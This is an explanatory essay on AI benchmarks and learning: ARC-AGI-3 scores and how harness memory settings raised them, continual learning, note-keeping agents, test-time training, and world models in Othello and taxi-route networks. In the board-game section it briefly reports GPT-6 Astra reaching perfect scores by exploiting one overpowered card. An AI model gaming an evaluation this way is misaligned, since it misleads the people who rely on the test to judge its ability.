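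Language models' scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models without step-by-step reasoning still do poorly on these puzzles. Being able to write out intermediate steps seems to have been essential, although o3 had also trained on the public puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses puzzles that take people about five minutes each. By November 2026, the best models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

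Those scores may overstate the models' ability. ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained them on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games: 25 are public, 55 are for testing leading models (the *semi-private* set) and 55 are for an annual competition. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. One is a maze with turrets to disarm. In another, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's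 earlier path, so the player has to plan runs in which ghosts hold switches open. Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones, so players get stuck if they can't use what they learned in earlier levels.

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Each person saw a game only once. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 reached the end. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

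The score compares how many actions a model and a person need. If h is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and a is the model's number, the model's score for that level is

min((h/a)², 1.15).

The score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so if people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25%, not 50%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring penalises models that try everything until something works, and the limit of 115% stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. A model that clears the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Only moves in the game count, not thinking. The human standard is a little stricter than the median person's performance, because each level's median excludes people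 who gave up on it.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by the two models, which also scored below 1%. The models noticed what individual keys did but failed to turn this into rules for the whole game. They mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they cleared a level by luck and took a wrong theory into the next one. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong idea, while GPT-5.5 often found the right one and didn't stick with it. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that two objects moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. But a player that forgot its conclusions after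 every move would behave in much the same way.

### Two settings

Something close to this happened to a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every action and truncated the conversation at 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes it had made with them, but not the plans behind those moves.

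OpenAI ran the same model on the public games, but kept its earlier reasoning and compacted its context instead of truncating it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%. The two changes therefore closed 25 points of a roughly 35-point gap, or about 70%.

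That is the most direct answer available to how much of the gap is missing memory, but it's a rough one. OpenAI was testing its own model and gives no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which helped more. The score is also squared, which exaggerates some differences. If a model finished every level, 13.3% would correspond to about 2.7 times as many actions as people need, and 38.3% to about 1.6 times. In at least one game, though, the gain went beyond efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

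OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view. ARC Prize's harness removed this form of memory, and OpenAI's experiment restored it. The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol needs its earlier reasoning, but not that memory is what the model lacks in ordinary use, where that reasoning is already available.

### A complete record of the game

Fox and colleagues tested the effect of adding a searchable log to an agent's usual memory. They compared two versions of an agent. Both used the same model, could run code and write notes, and had a context window of about 250,000 tokens. In one version, the harness also saved every action and the resulting screen to a log file that the model could search with code. The log covered only the model's own play, but it included screens the model had not seen, because the model could make up to 20 moves in one turn and then saw only the final screen.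 Any gain may therefore come partly from the extra screens.

The log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5. The gains were clearest in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules, as expected if memory was the problem. Scores rose steadily with more powerful ways of searching the log, while extra tools for writing notes added little. The models seem to have omitted information from their notes that they later needed.

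The researchers found something similar in NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions and ends for good when the character dies. An agent that could consult its log from earlier attempts scored up to 2.2 times as high as one without a log.

The quality of the model also mattered a great deal. With the log, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reached 42.4% and 41.2% on the public games, while Fable 5 reached 97.4% with much the same memory. However, Fable 5 was allowed more actions, and its score counts the better of two attempts at each game.

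### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the model developer's memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

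The amount of reasoning made a large difference in the first case and almost none in the second. With only its notes, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6% at the same two settings. Thinking harder before each move can apparently make up for some of the lost memory, since the model can work things out again. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter gave 96.7%. A model at that setting presumably has little hidden reasoning to retain, so most of the benefit there may have come from keeping and summarising the conversation itself. (Small differences in this experiment mean little, because ARC Prize uses a single run and doesn't average.)

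Where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter also ran about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens. The 99.9% run still cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

In its run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, with models needing much more exploration even in games they eventually solved. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

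Other developers caught up within weeks. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't label the harnesses, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 100% came from a run with the provider adapter. Weaker models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small gets 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games. The annual competition, whose winning programs run offline and are open to anyone, ended in December with a best score of 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

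### Better memory or better weights?

Some of these comparisons change the memory and keep the weights. Others keep the harness and change the model.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% → 38.3% |
| Memory | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, semi-private games | 62.7% → 98.6% |
| Weights: GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, semi-private games | 7.8% → 62.7% |
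| Weights: Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | Standard harness, semi-private games | 0.5% → 30.2% |

Better weights and better memory both matter, and we can't give each a fixed share of the gap. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol with poor memory, better weights add 55 points and better memory then adds 36. In the other order, better memory would probably add something like the 25 points it added on the public games, and better weights would add most of the rest. We can't check this exactly because the public and semi-private games differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier, but its later testing policy describes them as harder.

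Better weights also improve memory indirectly, because under the Standard harness a model's memory depends on the quality of its notes. Astra's notes were unusually precise, written in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. So part of the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% may come from keeping better notes in the same space.

Some of the improvement in weights might also come from practice at this kind of game. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, after ARC-AGI-3 became public, though ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits its 30.2% score to strong logical reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning found much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games he runs, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on one that combined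 rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and Ning agreed that the gains on Witness were broad.

### What counts as a fair harness?

ARC Prize had good reason to give every model the same plain harness, since it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built software around it. To show how easily a harness can inflate scores, it released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. An earlier harness by the Duke team raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. People can play the games without any briefing, and ARC Prize argued that a truly general AI should be able to do so too.

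This objection doesn't apply well to OpenAI's settings, because OpenAI had built them for other products. When OpenAI published its comparison, Chollet said that harnesses containing knowledge about the benchmark are off limits, but general settings that any customer can use are fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). He accepted that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

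People still mix up the two scores when both are published. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage. It adds that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model.

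### Is a harness part of the architecture?

In the narrow sense, a network's architecture is its layers and connections, which neither OpenAI's settings nor the Duke log changed. A *cognitive* architecture also includes memory, so a new harness is a new cognitive architecture. The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. According to ARC Prize, chain of thought began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to move into models in the same way.

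For the choice between a missing part and a ceiling, the label matters less than whether the change brought in new information. Retained reasoning is text that the model wrote itself, so it adds nothing from outside. The Duke log is a less clean case, because it includes screens from the middle of a turn that the model hadn't seen, but these too come only from the model's own play. Neither tells the model the rules of a game. A ceiling on what the models had learned in training therefore can't explain the scores that rose when only the memory changed. Someone who took the results of March 2026 as proof that language models can't adapt to new situations would have been drawing a conclusion partly about the harness. (The models had learned from more than text, so this says little about a text-only learner.)

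How far this extends beyond the games is uncertain. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow scope, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that a perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a complete record of a game contains nearly all the evidence about it. Records of a negotiation or a laboratory experiment are much less reliable guides, because people can change their minds and the important cause may not have been recorded.

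Missing memory is also a poor explanation for some other gaps between people and models. Google's easy questions about pictures fit into a single prompt, so a model that misreads one hasn't forgotten anything. The same is true when a model chooses between two research proposals that are both in its context window. Memory should matter most in long tasks where the model learns something early and needs it later.

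Even there, the harness does all the remembering, because Astra started its last game with the same weights as its first.

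## Does it matter that a model stops learning after training?

GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC games without any change to its weights, so the lack of lasting learning didn't hold it back there. But each game is self-contained, while a job can go on for years. Some researchers think the main thing language models lack is *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills and facts while in use, and that keeping notes can't replace it.

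### Why developers freeze the weights

Models stop learning after training partly for practical reasons. One set of weights serves millions of people at once, so a change made for one customer would affect all the others and might leak that customer's documents. Developers also test a model before they release it, and the results would no longer apply if the model kept changing.

Training a network on something new tends to damage what it has already learned, because all its skills share the same weights. A network with two weights, a and b, can show this. Suppose it answers one question with a + b and another with a, and the right answers are 2 and 3. Training on the first question has left both weights at 1, so that answer is correct. If the network now trains only on the second question, a rises to 3 and b stays at 1, because it doesn't affect that answer. The second answer is now right,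 but the first has become 4. Training on the two questions in turn would have found a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. As the network learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one.

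Pretraining avoids forgetting by mixing all subjects together, so the network never spends long on one. Later training can do the same by mixing old examples in with the new ones, a method called *replay*. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or leave the old weights alone and add a few new ones for each task. However, replay requires the old data and the computing time to process it again, and restricting changes to the weights limits how much the network can learn.

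### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves the problem with two stores, a theory known as *complementary learning systems*. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly records single events. The cortex, the brain's large outer layer, slowly learns what many examples have in common. The hippocampus replays recent memories to the cortex, partly during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns them alongside everything else it knows.

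Their main demonstration used a network that had learned facts about animals and plants, such as that a canary can fly and a salmon can swim. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When the network trained on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but its knowledge of other animals deteriorated. When it trained on the penguin occasionally, mixed in with the other examples, it learned more slowly but its existing knowledge suffered very little. McClelland later found that a network can absorb a new fact quickly if the fact fits what it already knows, so the risk to existing knowledge is greatest when the new information is surprising.

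On this theory, a language model with a harness has something like both stores, with the context window and files as the fast one and the weights as the slow one. But it doesn't transfer what is in the fast store to the slow one. Developers partly do this when they train the next model on newer data, but that happens every few months, for everyone at once, and doesn't teach the model a particular company's way of working.

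### Intelligence without new memories

People with amnesia show how much thinking can survive without this transfer. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test and 67 on a memory scale, both of which have an average of 100. He could hold a conversation and follow an argument as long as nothing interrupted him.

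Reasoning within a session and learning across sessions are separate abilities, and a system can be good at one while lacking the other. H.M.'s memory loss was still severe. After six months of mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays at a rehabilitation centre, he couldn't describe the job.

The comparison is imperfect, because parts of H.M.'s brain could still learn. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days although he didn't remember doing it before. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged in childhood, in one case at birth. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and had a roughly normal knowledge of facts. A language model with a complete log has nearly the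 opposite problem, because it can have a perfect record of events but doesn't gradually turn them into skill.

### The employee who improves

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the ability to keep learning is the most important thing models lack. In a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he described trying to get models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying up transcripts. He wrote that Claude 4 Opus could do this, but that he still hired a person because the model couldn't improve over time and learn his preferences. A new employee may be of little use in the first weeks, then become valuable by noticing mistakes and learning how the place works. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even though models could do many of the tasks involved.

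Patel doesn't think written notes solve this. In an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a beginner who tries to play the saxophone, fails and writes down what went wrong. Another beginner reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them, and so on. However good the notes became, nobody would expect the tenth student to play well, because playing takes practice and is hard to put into words.

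In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that if a model that learns like a person were close, there would be little point in building in those skills beforehand, because the model could learn them at work. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because companies also train new employees before sending them to clients, and it makes sense to teach a skill once when millions of customers need it.

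Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and objects to the term "continual learning" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In his view, all learning is continual and a separate training phase is unusual. Sutton and Javed, a former student with whom he founded a company called Oak Lab, base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, which it has to keep correcting for the part of the world it is in. Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made a related argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal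 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Patel and Sutton are often quoted together, but they disagree about what to do. Patel thinks an otherwise very capable system is missing a part. Sutton thinks language models are about a quarter of intelligence and that the field should build agents that learn from experience from the start. In his proposed design, *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns all the time and each weight has its own learned step size, which could let weights that hold settled knowledge change slowly while others change fast. His view also implies that human text is the wrong thing to learn from, so it is closer to the idea that learning from text has a limit.

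Sutton also told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called *continual backpropagation*. The published evidence for the algorithm concerns a different problem, which is that networks can get worse at learning anything new as training continues. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few units that the network hardly uses. This matters for any system meant to learn for years, but keeping a network able to learn doesn't by itself preserve what it learned before.

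People at AI companies have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. It also quotes his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### Can notes do the work?

One reply to Patel is that models already learn on the job by writing things down. The software developer Reece (2026) found the memory files that OpenAI's coding tool had kept about his work, 7 megabytes of short notes, "almost indistinguishable from learning". The saxophone story may also make notes look less useful than they are. A person can't learn finger movements just by reading instructions, but much office work is reading and writing, and a model can apply a written instruction as soon as it reads it. A note such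 as "cut the filler words but keep the jokes" covers most of what a transcript editor has to learn.

Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving agents a series of related tasks. The best designs compare an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent starting fresh on each task, because a strong model can score well without learning anything from the earlier ones.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built tasks in six fields with a hidden regularity that an agent can find only by working on them. In one, it answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have meaningless names and whose prices are in cents for one category of product and in dollars for others. The score depends on how few queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues measure the gain from experience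 as

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

An agent that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has captured 20 of the 80 points available, a gain of 25%. The best system gained 25.4% and was also the simplest, keeping the whole history in the context window. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a system that wrote and reread notes gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1%, while a more elaborate memory system gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Agents often kept a wrong early belief after feedback contradicted it. In a task about disease studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because misleading correlations distracted them.

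In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time, the agents' best solutions averaged 24 points higher, on a scale of 100, when they kept their files and history. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, so memory mostly let the agents start sooner. Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions with memory, and the two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with it.

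Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the notes mattered. Each agent started a fresh session with its own notes on related problems, notes on unrelated ones, or none. Relevant notes changed how agents searched but didn't reliably improve the final result. In one case, a very specific note kept Sonnet using a weaker kind of model than it might have found by exploring. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

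The *Continual Learning Exam*, written by more than 50 professionals, comes closer to Patel's employee. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent has to pass each one to receive the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all the assignments and finished the whole series in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These figures are low partly because failing an assignment also forfeits the ones after it. An agent that passed 75% of the assignments it reached, with no change from first to last, would pass 46% of all the assignments and finish 24% of the series. These totals therefore don't show whether the agents were learning, and the later assignments may have been harder.

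### Ten rounds of a board game

The clearest change over the year came in a test by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The test uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness. The part Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. The agents play it repeatedly and may keep notes, but they are scored only on the last rounds.

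Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the choice can double the achievable score, but the agents kept trying much the same few decks. When the researchers gave them an experienced player's strategic advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Better storage alone won't solve the problem, because the agents learned little even from good notes.

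Newer models did better with the same kind of notes. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the institute then banned. After Gemini 4 Neon came out in November, Ou wrote in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

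The comparison with people is rough. Thirteen people completed Epoch's trial, and Epoch measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two, while for models it compared separate long and short runs. People knew that the early games didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. Still, models went from no visible learning to nearly human gains in about five months, even though their weights were frozen during play. Training had improved their skill at taking notes and acting on them. This counts against Patel's claim that notes can't carry a skill, at least for a skill that consists of decisions.

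However, ten playthroughs take a person about 20 to 40 hours, so the test covers about a week's work. Patel's employee improves over months, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of models and people over that long. None of these experiments changed the model's weights, so they can't show whether that would have worked better than notes.

### Changing the weights in use

*Test-time training* is a family of methods that do change them. Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues published one of the clearest in December 2025, as *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model can look back at only a short stretch of recent text. To remember the rest, it trains on the text as it reads. It divides the text into chunks, and after chunk i it makes the same kind of update as in pretraining:

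W_i = W_(i−1) − η × (gradient of L_i at W_(i−1)).

W_i is the model's weights after chunk i, L_i measures how badly the model predicted that chunk, and η is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. If a contract defines "the Supplier" on page 1, the update makes that definition slightly more likely to influence predictions on page 90, even though page 1 is no longer in the context window.

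Ordinary weights don't learn well from a few small updates, so the researchers also changed the original training. Normally it looks for weights that predict well as they are. Here it looks for starting weights W_0 that make the total

L_1(W_0) + L_2(W_1) + L_3(W_2) + …

as small as possible. Each chunk is scored with the weights that reading the earlier chunks produced, so training rewards starting weights that learn well from what they read. The price is slower training, because the program has to work out how a change in the starting weights affects every update that follows.

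With 3 billion weights, the model benefited as much from longer text as a standard transformer that could look back at everything, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. It should be worse at retrieving an exact phrase, because it compresses the text into its weights and doesn't keep the original. The larger limitation is that it resets to the same initial weights, W_0, for every new document. Unlike H.M., who kept his mirror-drawing skill, it retains nothing it learned in earlier sessions. The *Continual Learning Exam* paper counts test-time training as continual learning only when the useful changes last into later work. Keeping those changes brings back the problem of catastrophic forgetting.

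Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google addressed that problem in *Nested Learning*, also from 2025. Their design, called Hope, has several memories that update at different speeds. The fast ones adapt to the current text, and the slow ones retain longer-lasting knowledge. This resembles the two stores of the 1995 theory but adds intermediate speeds. The published tests used small models, so it is unclear whether the design would protect a leading model's knowledge over months of use.

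### A child's words and a model's tokens

A model that learns in use also has to learn from very little data. A podcast editor may get a few hundred corrections a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes seriously the worry that current methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which might take years or decades to collect, but it is not convinced that this would stop AI progress from accelerating.

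Children have much higher *sample efficiency* than language models in pretraining, meaning they need far less experience to learn. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. He suggested several possible reasons for the gap, including that children start with some concepts, connect words with what they see and hear, and talk with people who respond to them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

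Part of the gap comes from how developers train models. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train models on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child needs to learn a language. In the first round, in 2023, the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, many of which involve picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. In the 2024 round, a model's results depended strongly on how much computing its training used, so some of what huge models gain from more text can also come from using more computing on less text. Teams had less success when they imitated childhood more closely. Ordering the text from easy to hard mostly failed to help in the first round, and in the second, no entry trained on both pictures and words beat the organisers' baseline. The 2025 round added a track in which models learn by interacting with a teacher.

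These contests show that learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words. They provide much less evidence about everything else a model learns, since 100 million words can't contain all of medicine, law and programming, and no child learns those by age ten either.

A model's efficiency also depends on whether we measure learning in context or learning through changes to its weights. Astra learned the ARC games in context and needed fewer actions than most people. Changing the weights through pretraining remains slow. But pretraining may produce the ability to learn quickly in context, because predicting trillions of tokens of varied text rewards a model for working out quickly what sort of document it is reading.

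### Should evolution count as training?

Comparing models with children may be unfair to models, since every child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. In an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, summarised in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel said that evolution hands down a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because everything it has found must fit into the genome. He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so 2 bits per letter are enough and the total is 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. The genome is so small that most of the detail in an adult's head must have come from that person's own life.

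The genome is small, but it can still encode a great deal of skill. A foal walks within hours of birth, which it can't have learned from experience. Karpathy agreed that the genome must include learning algorithms, but he was less interested in copying it because developers are trying to make something useful rather than an animal. On that view, pretraining is a cruder substitute for evolution and childhood together, giving a model both knowledge and the ability to learn from its context.

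How much of a person's ability we credit to evolution rather than childhood learning affects how remarkable a child's learning looks, but it doesn't affect Patel's comparison, because the employee's months on the job come after both.

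## Do language models have world models, and do they use them?

An employee who improves over months is partly learning how the workplace reacts, such as which client prefers a phone call or what happens when an invoice is late. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind holds this kind of knowledge as a small model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tests alternatives on it before anything happens. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on the idea, gives the example of a glass knocked off a table. A child of five or six says it will break. A chatbot may write several hundred words about potential energy and stress waves, but it is much harder to tell whether anything inside it corresponds to the falling glass.

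Researchers who build agents usually define a world model as a function f that takes the current state s of a situation and an action a, and predicts the next state:

s′ = f(s, a).

Others use the term for any internal record of the state. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the same article that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. Encoding a situation is different from using the encoding. A model *encodes* a situation if its internal activity contains the state, such as where the pieces are on a board. It *uses* the encoding if it predicts the results of possible actions from it and chooses accordingly.

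### A network that learned the Othello board

Othello is a game for two players on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, which depend on all the earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, and the network learned to predict the next square without ever seeing a board or the rules. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games.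 That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network by training a *probe*, a small second network, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, or about one per board. A probe on an untrained copy of the network got 26% wrong, so the first probe wasn't just computing the board from the list of moves.

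A successful probe shows only that the network's activity contains the information. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues altered that activity partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed one disc as a different colour, while keeping the list of moves the same. If the network worked out legal moves from an internal board, its predictions should then match the altered board, and they nearly always did. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 if its predictions hadn't changed. The method worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game.

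Later research strengthened the case. The original probe had to be fairly complicated, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple weighted sum is enough if the squares are labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout from their internal features with up to 99% accuracy.

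Training a network only to predict the next token can give it an internal state that it uses. The Othello network uses that state for little, though, because it only has to work out which moves are legal now. Its training never rewarded it for winning or for comparing where two moves would lead.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict the next step well without tracking the state correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and can choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

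Their main experiment used New York taxi rides. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Networks with up to 1.5 billion weights learned to predict the next direction. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks generated for new pairs of places were possible to drive, and the network that learned from shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection in over 90% of cases.

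Then the researchers forced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| What the network learned from | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
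| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, judging from the size of the data set. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour. The network's 69% is therefore roughly what we would expect if almost any detour caused it to fail.

The network that learned from random wandering did much better, but its map was also wrong. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When two different routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the network didn't treat them as equivalent about half the time. A network with a correct map would always treat them as equivalent, because where a driver can go next doesn't depend on how they got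 there.

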